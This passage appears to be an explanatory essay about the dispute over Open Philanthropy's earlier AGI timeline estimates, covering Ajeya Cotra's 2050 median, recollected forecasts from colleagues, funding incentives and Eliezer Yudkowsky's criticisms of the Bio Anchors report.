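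The people around Cotra would mostly have pushed her toward a date earlier than 2050. A commenter on the EA Forum copy of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* had asked eight researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2017 to draw their probability curves for AGI without seeing one another's. The medians were 2024, 2032, 2034 (three times), 2035, 2054 and 2079. The philosopher Toby Ord's median that year was 15 years away. Another recollection in the discussion was that close advisers to Open Philanthropy's staff expected AGI in 10 to 20 years, and that people around the organization generally expected it sooner than the report forecast. These are memories and a very small sample, but they make it hard to believe that Cotra chose 2050 to please her friends.

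Pressure on what people said in public is easier to document. A commenter under *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* recalled a private 2018 talk by about two people whom Open Philanthropy treated as senior advisers. The speakers wanted to take early dates seriously but insisted on confidentiality, because they feared others would conclude that AI was important but not that it was dangerous. Cotra kept her report quiet for a similar reason. An outsider could therefore have thought Open Philanthropy expected AI later than many of its staff did.

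Yudkowsky's supporters also pointed to what Open Philanthropy rewarded. One commenter noted that its contest for essays that might change its views gave all the prize money to arguments for later dates and lower risk. The contest took place well after 2020, so it is little evidence of how Cotra chose her numbers. Another commenter, on the post about moderates, alleged that Open Philanthropy had given Yudkowsky's institute only a third of the money it might have given, and had openly said this was for signalling reasons. The commenter compared the effect of such incentives to the way many people will compliment a dictator's clothes even if he never asked them to.

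The suspicion that the funder had held back Davidson's 2023 model until after ChatGPT's release turned out to have little support. An engineer who worked on the model said that the basic argument had existed in a spreadsheet since at least December 2021 and that the following year went into feedback and checks. Even the commenter who first proposed the social-pressure explanation called that explanation "worryingly difficult to properly falsify".

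### Decisions made with a wrong date

Karnofsky had said in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that he saw the report as a tool for informing timelines, not as a complete forecast. Yudkowsky complained in 2025 that Open Philanthropy had used it as more than that. He recalled its staff telling him in person that Cotra's and Carlsmith's reports represented the outlook that would determine his institute's chances of funding. He asked for evidence that anyone with a median timeline of less than thirty years had controlled substantial money before ChatGPT, and said that invitations to parties and tolerance of dissent would not count.

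Someone familiar with the organisation's decisions replied under *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* that many of its staff had expected AGI within thirty years. The person added that most of the AI safety money had gone to projects aimed at early AGI, because these staff also thought they could do more good if it came early. The person wasn't sure how to measure this, and nobody produced a breakdown of the grants. But it is a plausible way to act on a wide distribution of timelines, since a funder that gives transformative AI an 18% chance by 2036 can reasonably spend more than 18% of its money on that possibility if few others are preparing for it.

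Yudkowsky thought that acknowledging a small chance of early AI was itself harmful. He compared it to a passenger in an expensive suit standing up on a sinking ship, as people begin to move towards the lifeboats, and announcing a 10% chance that it will sink within a week. He also believed that grants offered on those terms tended to pay for papers that made things worse. The analogy assumes that the passengers would otherwise have listened to the person shouting a warning. In 2020 most people with money or influence thought AGI was very far away, and the report's date of 2050 seemed alarmingly early to them.

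Yudkowsky wrote that he would probably not have minded the report if Open Philanthropy had labelled it as obviously wrong but possibly useful to build on. One participant remembered Kokotajlo arguing in a 2022 talk that AGI was about ten years away and saying that he stood on Cotra's shoulders. Yudkowsky doubted that anything sound could be built on her work.

A commenter on *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* described handling a similar question without giving a figure. In 2015 the commenter's employer wanted to know how large the market for carbon-fibre car parts would be in 2025, but reasonable assumptions gave answers that differed by a factor of more than a thousand. The commenter persuaded the employer to leave the figure out, explained why in the introduction, and drew a flowchart of possible outcomes and how a company should respond to each.
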